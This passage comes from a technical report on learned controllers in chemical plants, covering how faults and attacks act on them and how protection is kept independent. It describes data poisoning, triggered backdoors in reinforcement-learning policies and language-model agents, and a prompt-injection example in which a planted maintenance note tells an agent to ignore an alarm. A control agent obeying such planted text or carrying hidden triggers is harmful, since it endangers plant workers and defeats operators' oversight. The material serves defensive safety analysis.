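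After the test, the policy ran for a year in which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C and the raw material changed daily. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. By the 2026 conference it had been in service for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model. That is a long practical trial, but four years on one column cannot establish the very low failure rates that engineers require of safety functions.

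The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam. In a footnote to its announcement of the adoption, Yokogawa (2023) measures the cut against the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level. Donepudi and colleagues apply the same percentage to the steam consumption of the whole column, which may be a larger quantity. Both compare the learned controller with manual control, so the figure does not show how much a better conventional controller would have saved. The plant's failed attempts suggest that one would have been hard to build.

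Yokogawa's accounts also differ on whether the policy changed. In its 2023 announcement, the company said the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and presented this as a sign of robustness. According to the later case study, a new and more stable version started up in April 2022, after scheduled maintenance. Both can be true if the old model still worked and the team chose to improve it. In that case, the four years of service cover at least two versions, and the 35-day test is direct evidence about only the first.

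ENEOS Materials did not rely on the policy for safety, and Sakura's principle was that the model "was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted the policy's commands. These limits are a simple form of safety filter, which checks a controller's output and replaces it if necessary. The existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and the operators could stop the AI at any time.

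Some of these safeguards are more independent than others. Yokogawa's DCS contains interlocking functions and works alongside separate emergency shutdown equipment. Alarms and interlocks inside the DCS can catch a bad command from the policy, but a fault or an intruder in the DCS could affect them as well as the valves. Conventional automation never managed this column's two valves, so stopping the AI and returning to "normal DCS operation" means that people have to adjust them by hand again and need to remember how.

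### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018 from a method for training robots with many moving joints. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a great many trials, and the parts of FKDPP's name describe ways to reduce that number.

"Factorial" refers to splitting the commands into separate factors. Nine valves with 20 possible settings each have 512 billion combinations, but a program that handles each valve separately has only 9 × 20 = 180 settings to score. A kernel measures how similar two states are, so the program can estimate the value of a new state from similar ones it has already encountered. Dynamic policy programming keeps each new policy close to the previous one, which prevents a few misleading trials from causing a sudden change.

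Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, tested a closely related algorithm with a faster kernel approximation. On a commercial simulator of a whole chemical plant, it learned a stable policy without knowledge of the plant's equations. It increased production and performed about as well as an advanced model-based controller. This is evidence that the approach can handle a large process, but matching a good conventional controller is a more modest result than the one at ENEOS Materials, where the comparison was with people.

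Yokogawa describes the reward in general terms. Its consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan explains in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that engineers set boundaries for the process and that the program incurs a larger penalty the further it moves from the desired outcome. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor whose group helped create FKDPP, considers reward design the key to the method and credits knowledge of process control for the policy's stability.

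Donepudi and colleagues report that FKDPP learned to control simulated distillation within about 30 trials, and they criticise APC because it typically takes seven to eight months to install. But an FKDPP project can take longer than that. Gopalakrishnan expects one to two years, and the project at ENEOS Materials took 18 months to the end of its test. Most of that time goes into checking that the controller is safe to use.

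### Larger plants and advisory models

Yokogawa's next major case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP policies control the removal of acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. A liquid amine absorbs the gases, and steam then heats the amine to drive them off so that the plant can reuse it. The policies have to work together because the amount of amine in circulation affects how much steam the next stage needs.

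Yokogawa trained the policies on a simulator, evaluated them, and introduced them in three phases until they controlled the core of the process. Yokogawa (2025) reports that the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. These were initial results, announced while a detailed evaluation was under way. As in Japan, the policies work through Yokogawa's DCS and depend on the plant's existing safety functions.

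A different company in the ENEOS group, ENEOS Corporation, runs learned controllers at its Kawasaki refinery with the AI company Preferred Networks. According to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023), one controller has run a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023 and adjusts nine valves at once. ENEOS (2024) reports that another has run a crude oil distillation unit since January 2024, monitoring 930 sensors, controlling 24 operating factors and adjusting 13 valves. The company says this second controller is more stable and efficient than manual operation, including during changes in crude oil, when the process is hardest to keep steady.

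The Kawasaki controllers act on far more equipment than the Yokkaichi controller, but the companies have said less about how they trained and constrained them. The two-day trial of autonomous operation at Kawasaki, announced in December 2021, came before Yokogawa's 35-day test, so Yokogawa's claim to a world first depends on what counts as autonomous control.

The German chemical company Evonik leaves the decision to its operators. Its subsidiary Evonik Oxeno uses a system called COMPAS at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Engineers built conventional simulations from physical laws and laboratory data and checked them against real operation. They then ran more than a million scenarios and trained AI models that reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. Evonik calls these grey-box models because they combine known physics with learned approximation. The scenarios include conditions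 that have rarely or never occurred in the plant, where a model trained only on past data would have to extrapolate.

One application separates 1-butene, another chemical raw material, from similar molecules. Operators used to keep product quality well above the specification, which took extra energy. A dashboard now recommends conditions that meet the specification with less steam, and the operator decides whether to use them. Evonik reports about 6% less steam per unit of product in the first applications and hopes to save 9% to 18% in the long term.

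The 6% comes from a paper that Evonik's researchers published in October 2026. Chemical Processing describes it as an average fall in daily steam use after the dashboard came into service in late 2024. A before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes, such as different raw material, and daily steam use would also fall if the plant produced less. The 6% is not directly comparable with the 40% at ENEOS Materials, which covers a narrower use of steam and a column that people had been adjusting by hand.

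Evonik is developing a way to send the models' results to its control systems automatically. Operators would then no longer approve the results, even if the models stayed the same. A separate project in Singapore is at an earlier stage. Evonik and the US industrial AI company Imubit (2026) announced an advisory trial there to estimate how long a catalyst will last, and they will decide on any further use after reviewing the results.

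### Buildings, water and power grids

In 2018, earlier than most chemical companies, Google let its AI directly control the cooling of several data centres, where operators had previously carried out its recommendations. Google's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* describes the cycle. Every five minutes, a system in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the best combination that satisfies its safety constraints. It sends the commands back to the data centre, where the local control system verifies them.

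Yokogawa trains its controllers in the cloud but runs them on site. Gopalakrishnan, who has a background in cybersecurity, says he is not comfortable opening a control system all the way to a cloud application. Google's arrangement depends on a connection from the cloud to the equipment, so it relies more on the check by the local control system.

Google's system may not be reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source, because predicting outcomes and choosing the best one is closer to predictive control. Google's earlier figure of 40% less cooling energy dates from when people still carried out the recommendations. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics objected that the figure had not been peer reviewed and that others could not reproduce it.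 The same paper cites savings of 14% to 21% from reinforcement learning in a working data centre.

The survey gives more weight to the evidence from two commercial buildings, where researchers ran live experiments with the equipment company Trane Technologies. The policy chose twelve set points and switched equipment on and off. Its designers could guarantee limits on the commands, such as a minimum set point. Limits on future temperatures were harder to guarantee because the policy could only predict whether a command would keep to them. The vessel has the same difficulty. Software can easily stop the steam valve from opening beyond 60%, but whether the pressure will stay below 12 bar depends on how the process responds.

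*GVFs in the Real World* (2023) tested learned predictions at a working drinking water treatment plant in Canada. The data were noisy and incomplete, and the plant switched between modes such as producing water and cleaning its filters. The study dealt with prediction, which would have to work before a learned controller could safely choose chemical doses.

Early research on power grids relied on simulation. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reported promising results in tens of thousands of scenarios on a standard test grid with 14 connection points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (Thayer and Overbye, 2020) tested grids with up to 500 points and found that learned control did not yet consistently beat conventional methods. If existing methods work as well, grid operators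 have less reason to accept a new kind of controller than ENEOS Materials had.

### AI agents in the control room

Vendors now also sell "AI agents" for control rooms, a label that covers several technologies. The agents at Fadhili are reinforcement-learning policies that turn measurements into commands. A language-model agent is a program that uses a model like those behind chatbots to read information, plan steps and operate other software. CISA places language-model agents mainly in the business levels of the network.

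Most of the new products advise plant staff. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* describes a system launched in September 2026, with four agents that look for early signs of trouble and help staff resolve it. Detection relies on models that learn how thousands of measurements normally relate to one another. In October 2026, Honeywell announced plans for an AI platform to support operating decisions at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria. The same month, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced plans for agents that would run near the equipment and work on control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy use.

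Honeywell's Experion Cognition makes automated decisions as well as recommendations, and its agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. Honeywell attributes this to "AI models", which could mean language models or other kinds. The company demonstrated the system in a live proof of concept at the petrochemical company Borouge's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi (*Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026). Borouge planned further work before deciding whether to use it more widely.

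On the example vessel, the operator who responds to the alarm handles abnormal situations, which is a different job from the one the policy does at ENEOS Materials. If an agent running on the control system took over that response, a single failure of that system could disable the controller, the alarm and the response to it, leaving the trip at 14 bar as the first remaining layer of protection.

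## How faults and attacks act through a learned controller

Accidental faults and deliberate attacks can both corrupt the measurements a learned controller receives, the data or simulator it learned from, the file that stores its policy, or the commands it sends. For example, a sensor can drift, or someone can falsify its reading. A conventional controller has most of the same weak points, and false readings and altered commands often affect both kinds in the same way. Learned controllers differ mainly in how they behave outside the range of conditions they trained on, and in how an engineer can check whether someone has changed them.

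### False measurements

Suppose the control sensor on the example vessel drifts until it reads 1 bar low. A PID controller moves the steam valve until the reading is 10 bar, which leaves the true pressure at 11 bar. A learned controller trained to hold 10 bar does the same. Either controller would also do this if an intruder subtracted 1 bar from a healthy sensor's reading. In every case the operators see a steady 10 bar, and they would notice the error only if they compared that reading with the alarm's sensor. If the alarm and the trip have their own sensors, they still act at 12 and 14 bar, but the vessel has less margin. If the steam valve then stuck fully open, the pressure would reach the trip point in 6 minutes instead of 8.

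Conventional controllers are also vulnerable to false sensor readings. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) found that such readings could drive reactor pressure to an unsafe level in the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The simulated attacker received every measurement and command in the plant. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* calls learned controllers inherently susceptible to manipulation because they depend on real-time observations, feedback loops and learned policies, but PID controllers also depend on the first two.

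The learned policy responds less uniformly to small errors than the PID controller does. With the vessel's PID constants, a false change of 0.1 bar always moves the first term by 2 percentage points of valve opening. A neural network that takes in many readings may barely respond to most small changes but respond strongly to a particular combination of them. An adversarial input is a set of readings that someone has altered slightly in the way that most disturbs the output.

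Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a policy to control the voltage on a simulated local grid with 123 connection points, where voltages should stay within 5% of their nominal value. Over 50 simulated days with correct readings, the grid averaged 0.54 voltage violations per hourly step. They then let an attacker with full knowledge of the policy change each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal value. A simple attack pushed 92% of the altered readings to that limit and raised the average to 2.50 violations. A more carefully calculated attack pushed only 44% of them to the limit but raised the average to 4.53, so the choice of false values mattered more than their size.

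The simple attack caused fewer violations but lowered the policy's average reward more, so an engineer who judged the controller by its reward would have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order. But a false change of 10% is twice the deviation that the grid permits, and a conventional voltage controller, which Chung and Zhang did not test, might also fail with errors that large.

Random faults and deliberate attacks can have very different effects on the same controller. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a learned program that prevents overloads by changing the connections on a simulated grid with 14 connection points. Each of 35 runs could last up to 28 simulated days. In the mildest random test, a new measurement fault appeared with a 20% chance every five minutes and lasted half an hour on average. The grid survived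 about 95% as long as it did with correct readings, and small false changes to the readings at every step also did little harm. But when the researchers trained an attacker to choose what to falsify and when, survival time fell below 30% of that with correct readings.

A controller could therefore pass a test with random sensor faults and still be easy to attack. The 30% figure may overstate what a hidden attack could do, because this attacker could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, which a simple plausibility check might catch. This study had no conventional baseline either.

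*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) compares learned and conventional control methods on a simulated process with one input and one output, using drifting, noisy and frozen readings. The controllers with a learned part had the lowest average error, while adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves by fixed rules, strayed further under drift and frozen readings. The learned part adjusted the constants of a PID controller, or the weights in model predictive control (MPC), within fixed bounds, and did not move the valve directly.

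Garcés and colleagues also found that a reward based on a classical stability test produced the most resilient controllers, while a reward for each quick reduction in error produced faster but less robust ones. One of their resilience measures needs careful interpretation, however, because a controller scores zero if its error only returns to its pre-attack level, which a plant owner would call a full recovery.

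Two other studies found advantages in keeping a conventional controller in the design. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, built a PID layer into a learned policy for a simulated reactor. The combination performed better than plain reinforcement learning or a fixed PID controller, and the PID layer made it more robust to disturbances that the policy could not observe. In a standard industrial simulation, Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used learning to find good operating values and a PID controller to hold them. Gu reports that this matched the best learned agent's performance and efficiency while keeping the reliability of a classical controller.

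Missing readings are usually easier to handle than false ones, because software can recognise a gap, while nothing marks a plausible false reading as wrong. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) tested a learned treatment-process simulator designed to cope with missing data. A short outage of one sensor raised the simulator's error for ammonium by 2.2%. The longest outage of several sensors raised its error for nitrate by 9.6%, the largest increase for any of the four substances. The simulator only advises operators, so these results are weak evidence of how a learned controller would behave with the same gaps.

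The harm a false reading can do also depends on which commands the controller can issue. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) studies traffic lights that learn from reports sent by vehicles. An attacker can influence the lights by sending false reports, without breaking into the controller. But the controller can choose only from a fixed set of signal phases that do not conflict, so false reports can lengthen queues but cannot give crossing streams of traffic green lights at the same time.

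### Unfamiliar conditions and model drift

Suppose the vessel's learned controller was trained only on pressures between 9 and 12 bar, and a disturbance takes the vessel to 13. The PID formula still applies. The error is −3 bar, so the first term closes the valve by 60 points. The learned policy also produces an output, but its training included no examples at 13 bar, so it might close the valve, barely move it, or open it.

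PID controllers also behave badly far from their normal range. The valve may already be fully shut, or the integral term may have grown so large that the controller responds late. Engineers know these faults well and can calculate them from three constants. When the only input is one pressure reading, they could also test the learned policy at 13 bar. They could not thoroughly test the controller on the Kawasaki crude oil unit, which monitors 930 sensors. Even if each sensor had only two possible values, there would be about 10²⁸⁰ combinations.

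Engineers therefore choose which unusual cases to test. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for industrial air compressors in simulation and tested it on hand-made inputs, including extreme values absent from its training. Its responses were physically plausible. It also used about 4% less energy than the installed industrial controller. Bezold and colleagues still want more research on rare and adversarial conditions before anyone fully endorses such controllers for safety-critical systems.

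A plant can also leave the training range slowly. In model drift, the process changes while the model stays the same, so the model's predictions or commands become less suitable. For example, scale builds up on heating surfaces, catalysts lose strength, or suppliers change the raw material. Suppose the vessel's steam valve must be 50% open to hold 10 bar when the heater is clean, but 60% open after scale builds up. A PID controller corrects for this by itself, because its integral term keeps growing until the reading is back at 10 bar.

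A simple learned policy that receives only the pressure and its rate of change has no integral term. It opens the valve wider only when the pressure is lower, so it might settle at 9.7 bar. The operators would see a small, steady error and could easily attribute it to the scale on the heater alone. A policy trained on the scaled heater would settle above 10 bar if maintenance staff cleaned it. Engineers can give a policy the accumulated error as an extra input, but someone has to foresee the need.

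In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, a difference between the simulator and the real process has a similar effect, since the policy learned offline is no longer the best one. The method corrects this mismatch by training the policy further on data from the running process, but the readings can then change the policy itself as well as the controller's next command.

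### Errors in the training data and the simulator

Records from a well-run plant contain few dangerous events, because operators and automatic trips stop most upsets early. A simulator built from two years of such records is likely to be least accurate in the conditions where a mistake matters most. The records may also contain errors. If the vessel's pressure sensor read 1 bar low throughout those two years, the simulator would reproduce that offset, and the policy would look correct in every simulated test.

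Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) examines controllers designed directly from recorded data. These controllers are linear, so they are much simpler than neural networks and allow a mathematical proof. A linear controller is stable if the factors by which deviations change at each step all lie between −1 and 1. A factor of 0.5, for example, halves a deviation at every step.

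In a batch reactor simulation by Digge and colleagues, the falsified data shifted every factor by 2. A deviation that appeared to be multiplied by 0.5 at each step would really be multiplied by 2.5, so it would grow from 0.1 to 3.9 in four steps. The design software passed the controller as stable because it checked it against the false data, but deviations in the true simulated reactor grew exponentially. Digge and colleagues proved that a shift of at least 2 makes the real process unstable under any linear controller that stabilises the process in the false data, however that controller was designed. The attacker does not need to know the equations of the process.

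If the shift were smaller than 2, some designs would stay stable on the real process. The false records also departed widely from the true ones after a few time steps, so an engineer who knew the plant's usual range might notice. In conventional design, the engineer first builds a model of the process from the data and can also check whether it makes physical sense. Methods that go straight from data to controller omit that step. But false data can also mislead an engineer using conventional methods, who will choose the wrong constants when tuning a PID controller with them.

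Researchers have studied false readings during operation more than poisoned training. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), a review of work on power grids, attributes this gap to a common assumption that training is secure. Tjhay and colleagues, for example, limit their tests to measurements because they assume the models and reward functions are in protected IT systems. The assumption is weaker when a vendor trains the policy in an office or a cloud service, because the plant's security does not cover those computers.

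An attacker can also poison a controller's training data in a way that a check for unusual sensor readings would miss. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) models such an attack on an electric vehicle charging station. The sensor readings in the training set are genuine but the target outputs are false, so the controller learns to draw the station's full 500 kilowatts regardless of the battery's charge or the condition of the local grid.

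*Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) describes corruption of the simulator used to train a robot. The attacker has no access to the robot's learning software, but falsifies the physical shape of objects that the robot handles in simulation, without needing to directly alter the training samples, labels or model parameters. A process simulator contains comparable elements, such as the heat capacity of a liquid or the flow through a valve at a given opening. An engineer could mistype one of these values, and the error would look the same as sabotage.

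### Hidden behaviour

Poisoned training can also produce a controller that works normally until a particular input, called the trigger, sets off hidden behaviour. Researchers call this a backdoor, but they don't mean the kind of hidden remote access that the Petro Rabigh intruders installed.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, falsified rewards during training to plant behaviour that a trigger activates. On simulated control tasks, the altered policies performed 71% to 82% worse than normal ones when the trigger was present, but only 2% to 5% worse when it was absent. The smaller loss would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs. *Fox in the Henhouse* examines the common practice of training alongside policies from other suppliers. False data from such a policy made up 3% of the training data but reduced the victim's returns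 by 80%, and the attack's highest success rate was above 90%.

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) provides the clearest evidence from physical equipment. The researchers altered five training episodes, a tenth of the total, so that ordinary workshop objects would trigger hidden behaviour, such as dropping a reel of solder wire while lifting it. One type of arm carried out the hidden behaviour in up to ten out of ten attempts when the trigger was present. When there was no trigger, the robot arms still completed tasks such as sorting by colour in up to ten out of ten attempts.

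On the vessel, a rare combination of readings might trigger the hidden behaviour of opening the steam valve fully. Reviews like those at ENEOS Materials would catch many kinds of bad policy, but they would probably miss a behaviour whose trigger never occurred during the tests. Once the trigger appeared, the operators would see the valve open for no obvious reason, and those who had learned to accept a controller's unfamiliar moves might wait before stepping in. A trip with its own sensor would still stop the heating at 14 bar.

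Conventional programs can also contain hidden instructions, but an engineer may find them by reading the code. Hidden behaviour in a neural network is harder to find because the network stores its behaviour in thousands or millions of numbers, with no explanation of what each one does.

### The model file and its updates

Staff can install the wrong version of a policy by mistake, or connect a policy that takes pressure in bar to a sensor that reports kilopascals. The unit error would probably be obvious at once, because the input would be a hundred times too large. An old version of the policy would be harder to notice, since it might work well until the raw material changed.

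An intruder who gains access to the file that stores a trained policy can change the policy, even if it was sound when training ended. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier research for considering only attackers with full access to training, and show that hidden behaviour can also be inserted afterwards. A plant that checked its vendor's data and training would therefore still have to protect the file in transit and on the computer that runs it.

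Attackers also alter conventional programs, as they did on US controllers in 2026, but an engineer can learn more from an altered program than from an altered learned controller. Comparing the program with the approved version might show that someone has changed a limit from 14 to 20. *SRLR* (2025) reconstructs the logic of a programmable logic controller from plant data so that engineers can detect tampering. One of its tests used data from a small water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators, recorded over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks.

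A checksum, a short code calculated from a whole file, can still show that a learned controller's file differs from the approved one. It can't show what the difference does or whether the approved file was sound. Retraining makes the comparison less useful because it may change most of the numbers in a network at once. If a plant installs a new version every few months, engineers expect the file to be different each time, and a malicious change could arrive with the legitimate ones.

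Retraining can also make a temporary fault permanent. If the vessel's sensor reads 1 bar low for a month, a PID controller with fixed constants works correctly again as soon as staff replace the sensor, but a policy that trained on that month's data may still misrepresent how the valve affects the pressure. Similarly, an intruder who could falsify readings for a month might influence the next version without reaching the model file. If staff keep the older version, as ENEOS Materials does, they can compare the new one with it.

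### Commands and agents that read text

If a command changes between the controller and the valve, it hardly matters whether the controller was learned. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) compared a fault that cut off a feed with an attack that closed the feed's valve, using simulations of the conventionally controlled Tennessee Eastman process. The flow dropped abruptly in both cases, and the two records were almost identical, so operators who looked only at that flow could not have told the fault from the attack. Both simulated plants shut down after 17 hours and 43 minutes because a liquid level had become too low.

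Some learned controllers have a further difficulty because they use their own previous commands as inputs. The voltage controller that Chung and Zhang tested receives the last positions it chose for several devices. If someone moved one of these devices, the controller would still receive the old position, which would no longer be consistent with the measured voltage. Its training might have included few such combinations.

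A controller can also send a dangerous command without any fault or attack downstream. *FLARE* (2026) asked five modest-sized language models to restore power on a simulated local grid, with incomplete or degraded observations. A guard program checked each proposed action. It let no unsafe action through and rejected 15,706 actions, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe. More than half of the unsafe actions would have overloaded equipment and overheated it. Giving the models the true state of the grid changed their results only slightly, which suggests that poor observations were not their main problem. The models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so the count is better evidence of the need for a guard than of how often a current model would make such mistakes.

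*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives a language-model agent a more limited role. After a fault such as a worn pump, the agent proposes new set points for the temperature, level and inlet flow of a simulated reactor, and three PID loops track them. The agent does not operate the valves directly, but bad set points can still move the process towards a limit.

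Agents of this kind act on text, which gives faults and attacks an entry point that neither a PID controller nor a reinforcement-learning policy has. An agent might follow an old procedure in the vessel's maintenance file that gives a set point of 12 bar, which was correct before engineers changed the process. An intruder could also use prompt injection, placing a false instruction in the same file, such as a note that the 12-bar alarm is faulty and needs no response. The intruder would need only write access to a document that the agent reads, which many plant staff and contractors have.

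Text can also trigger hidden behaviour. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) trained agents to respond to a rare phrase in the user's request followed by further signals in the material they read, so that no single phrase set off the full behaviour. The poisoned training also made the agents more robust, so an owner choosing between agents by their test results might prefer the compromised one. The study used general software agents and did not connect them to industrial equipment.

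### How far the experiments apply to plants

| Study | Test bed | Disturbance | Result | Conventional baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and Zhang | Simulated grid, 123 connection points | Voltage readings falsified by up to 10% | Violations per step rose from 0.54 to 4.53 | None |
| Tjhay and colleagues | Simulated grid, 14 connection points | Random faults, or an attacker that chose its moments | Survival about 95% of normal with the mildest random faults, below 30% under attack | None |
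| Garcés and colleagues | Simulated process with one input | Drift, noise and frozen readings | Lowest average error with a learned part | PID, MPC and adaptive control |
| Digge and colleagues | Simulated batch reactor | Falsified design data | Controller passed its stability check but was unstable | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated control tasks | Falsified rewards | 2% to 5% loss normally, 71% to 82% with the trigger | None |
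| *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* | Real robot arms | Five altered training episodes | Up to 10 out of 10 successes, both normally and with the trigger | None |

None of the grid or process experiments took place in a working plant, and only one compared learned controllers with conventional ones under the same false readings. In that comparison, the learned part did no harm. The experiments show that learned controllers can fail in these ways, but they are poor evidence that replacing a PID loop with a learned policy makes a plant more vulnerable.

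Simulations probably exaggerate some attacks. Chung and Zhang's attacker knows the whole policy and can alter every voltage reading at once, which in a real grid could mean access to many separate devices. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) makes a similar criticism of robotics research, because an attacker can usually manipulate only some of a robot's inputs. Real robots also have speed limits, smoothing and collision avoidance, which weaken many attacks that succeed in simulation. The paper nevertheless demonstrates a hidden behaviour on a small wheeled robot, triggered by printed patterns. Placing a pattern in view of a camera is easier than producing an unusual combination of pressures and flows inside a refinery.

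Simulations also leave out sticking valves, sensors that age at different rates, and unrecorded changes that operators make to the process. A policy tested in the simulator it was trained in is not exposed to these problems, so its accidental failures are likely to be more frequent in a plant than in simulation.

### When two layers share a sensor or a simulator

As long as the trip has its own sensor, logic and valve, a bad learned controller only causes the trip to act more often. In the layer of protection analysis, it raises f₀, the frequency at which control fails. If the vessel's learned controller lost control once in five years instead of once in ten, the expected burst frequency would double, from one to two bursts per 100,000 years. The owner could offset this increase with a trip that failed half as often when needed.

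If the controller and the trip shared a sensor that read 1 bar low, the trip would act at a true pressure of 15 bar, leaving 2 minutes instead of 4 before the relief valve opened. If the sensor read 2 bar low, the trip and the relief valve would act at the same pressure. A sensor frozen at 9.5 bar would be worse, because the controller would open the steam valve and the trip would never act, leaving only the relief valve to prevent a burst. If this happened once in 100 years, the expected number of bursts in 100,000 years would rise from 1 to 11. A shared compromise once in 100 years would cause the same increase, but the frozen reading could also come from a blocked pipe to the sensor.

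The rule against sharing sensors between a controller and a trip is much older than learned controllers, but they make sharing more tempting. A learned controller can use many more measurements than a PID loop, and the trip's sensor is often among the most accurate and best maintained. In the compressed-air system that Bezold and colleagues studied, pressure was one of the inputs that most influenced the policy's decisions. If a designer also gave such a policy the trip's pressure reading, one false value could both mislead the controller and disable the trip.

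Learned controllers also bring a newer kind of shared part, the simulator. Suppose engineers train the vessel's policy in a simulator and then use the same simulator to choose a limit on its commands. The simulated pressure never passes 12 bar while the steam valve is less than 60% open, so they set the limit at 60%. If the simulator understates how strongly the steam heats the vessel, the same error will make the policy open the valve too far and make the 60% limit too high. More simulated tests will not reveal the error, because the simulator will repeat it in each one.

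The same error can reach the safety system if its engineers also rely on the simulator, even if the control and safety systems share no cable, computer or password. Suppose the simulator predicts that full heating raises the pressure by 0.5 bar a minute, but the real rate is 1 bar a minute. The sensor, logic and shut-off valve need 3 minutes to stop the steam. The engineers expect the pressure to rise from 14 to 15.5 bar in that time, which is below the 16 bar at which the relief valve opens. It would actually reach 16 bar after 2 minutes, with the steam still on. If they also sized the relief valve from the simulated heating rate, it might be too small to stop the rise. The controller would then trigger the protection more often, and the protection would be weaker than the engineers had calculated.

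An intruder who altered that heating rate in the simulator could cause the same combination without entering the plant's network. The two systems could still be in separate security zones and pass a review of their connections, because the shared part was a file that engineers used months before either system went into service.

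## How to limit a learned controller and keep protection independent of it

A plant's owner can limit the effect of a learned controller's commands even without being able to predict everything the controller will do. Software can check each command and correct a bad one long before the plant trips, but it relies on measurements, models and computers that a fault or an intruder may also affect. Protection built from separate sensors, wiring and mechanical parts such as springs acts later and more bluntly, but it can work without the control system's software.

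### Limits on single commands

The simplest restriction is a clamp, a fixed cap on a command, such as a 60% limit on the example vessel's steam valve. A clamp needs no measurement, so a false pressure reading can't defeat it, and an engineer can test it in minutes. But the same limit applies in every condition, even though a cold vessel could safely take full heating and even 55% may be too much at 12.9 bar.

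A limit can instead depend on the plant's current state. One version predicts the next step and blocks any command that would take the plant outside its safe range there, but this can act too late. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares, 2026) gives an example in which a command can change speed by at most 0.5 per step and the position must stay between −1 and 1. From position 0.5 and speed 0.4, a command of zero leads to position 0.9, so the check allows it. One step later the position is 1.3 whatever the controller does, because the existing speed carries it there before a new command takes effect. Braking by 0.4 at the start would have stopped it at 0.9. Process plants have a similar momentum, since hot metal keeps heating a liquid after the steam valve has shut.

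### The Simplex arrangement

One way to allow for momentum is to switch to a simpler controller while that controller can still bring the system back to safety. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two is in control.

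To set the monitor's switching point, engineers need to know the region of attraction, the set of states from which the safe controller can bring the system back. On the vessel, the safe controller could shut the steam valve. Suppose that after full heating, the hot metal raises the pressure by another 0.6 bar once the valve has shut. If the monitor checks once a minute, full heating can add 0.5 bar between checks. To keep the pressure below 13 bar, the monitor must switch to the safe controller at 13 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 11.9 bar. If it returned control to the learned policy as soon as the pressure fell below 11.9 bar, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, so engineers set a lower point for switching back, such as 11 bar.

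If the estimate of the safe region is cautious, the monitor switches away from the learned controller early and often, and the owner loses much of that controller's benefit. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by giving the monitor several safe controllers to choose from, which widens the range in which the learned one may act. Their system, for mobile robots that follow a path, stayed safe when they injected faults.

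Nesti and colleagues tested their version on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. The neural network ran under Linux, while the safe controller, the monitor and the connections to sensors and motors ran in a protected domain on the same chip. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath both, kept them apart. This separation contains a crash or an intrusion on the Linux side, and if the network's output arrives too late, the monitor can use the safe controller's output instead. A flaw in the hypervisor could still expose both controllers, as it could in a plant where control and safety share a processor. Nesti and colleagues chose one chip because robots and vehicles often have tight limits on space, weight and power. A refinery rarely has these limits, so it can put the monitor and safe controller on a separate computer.

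### A barrier function on the vessel

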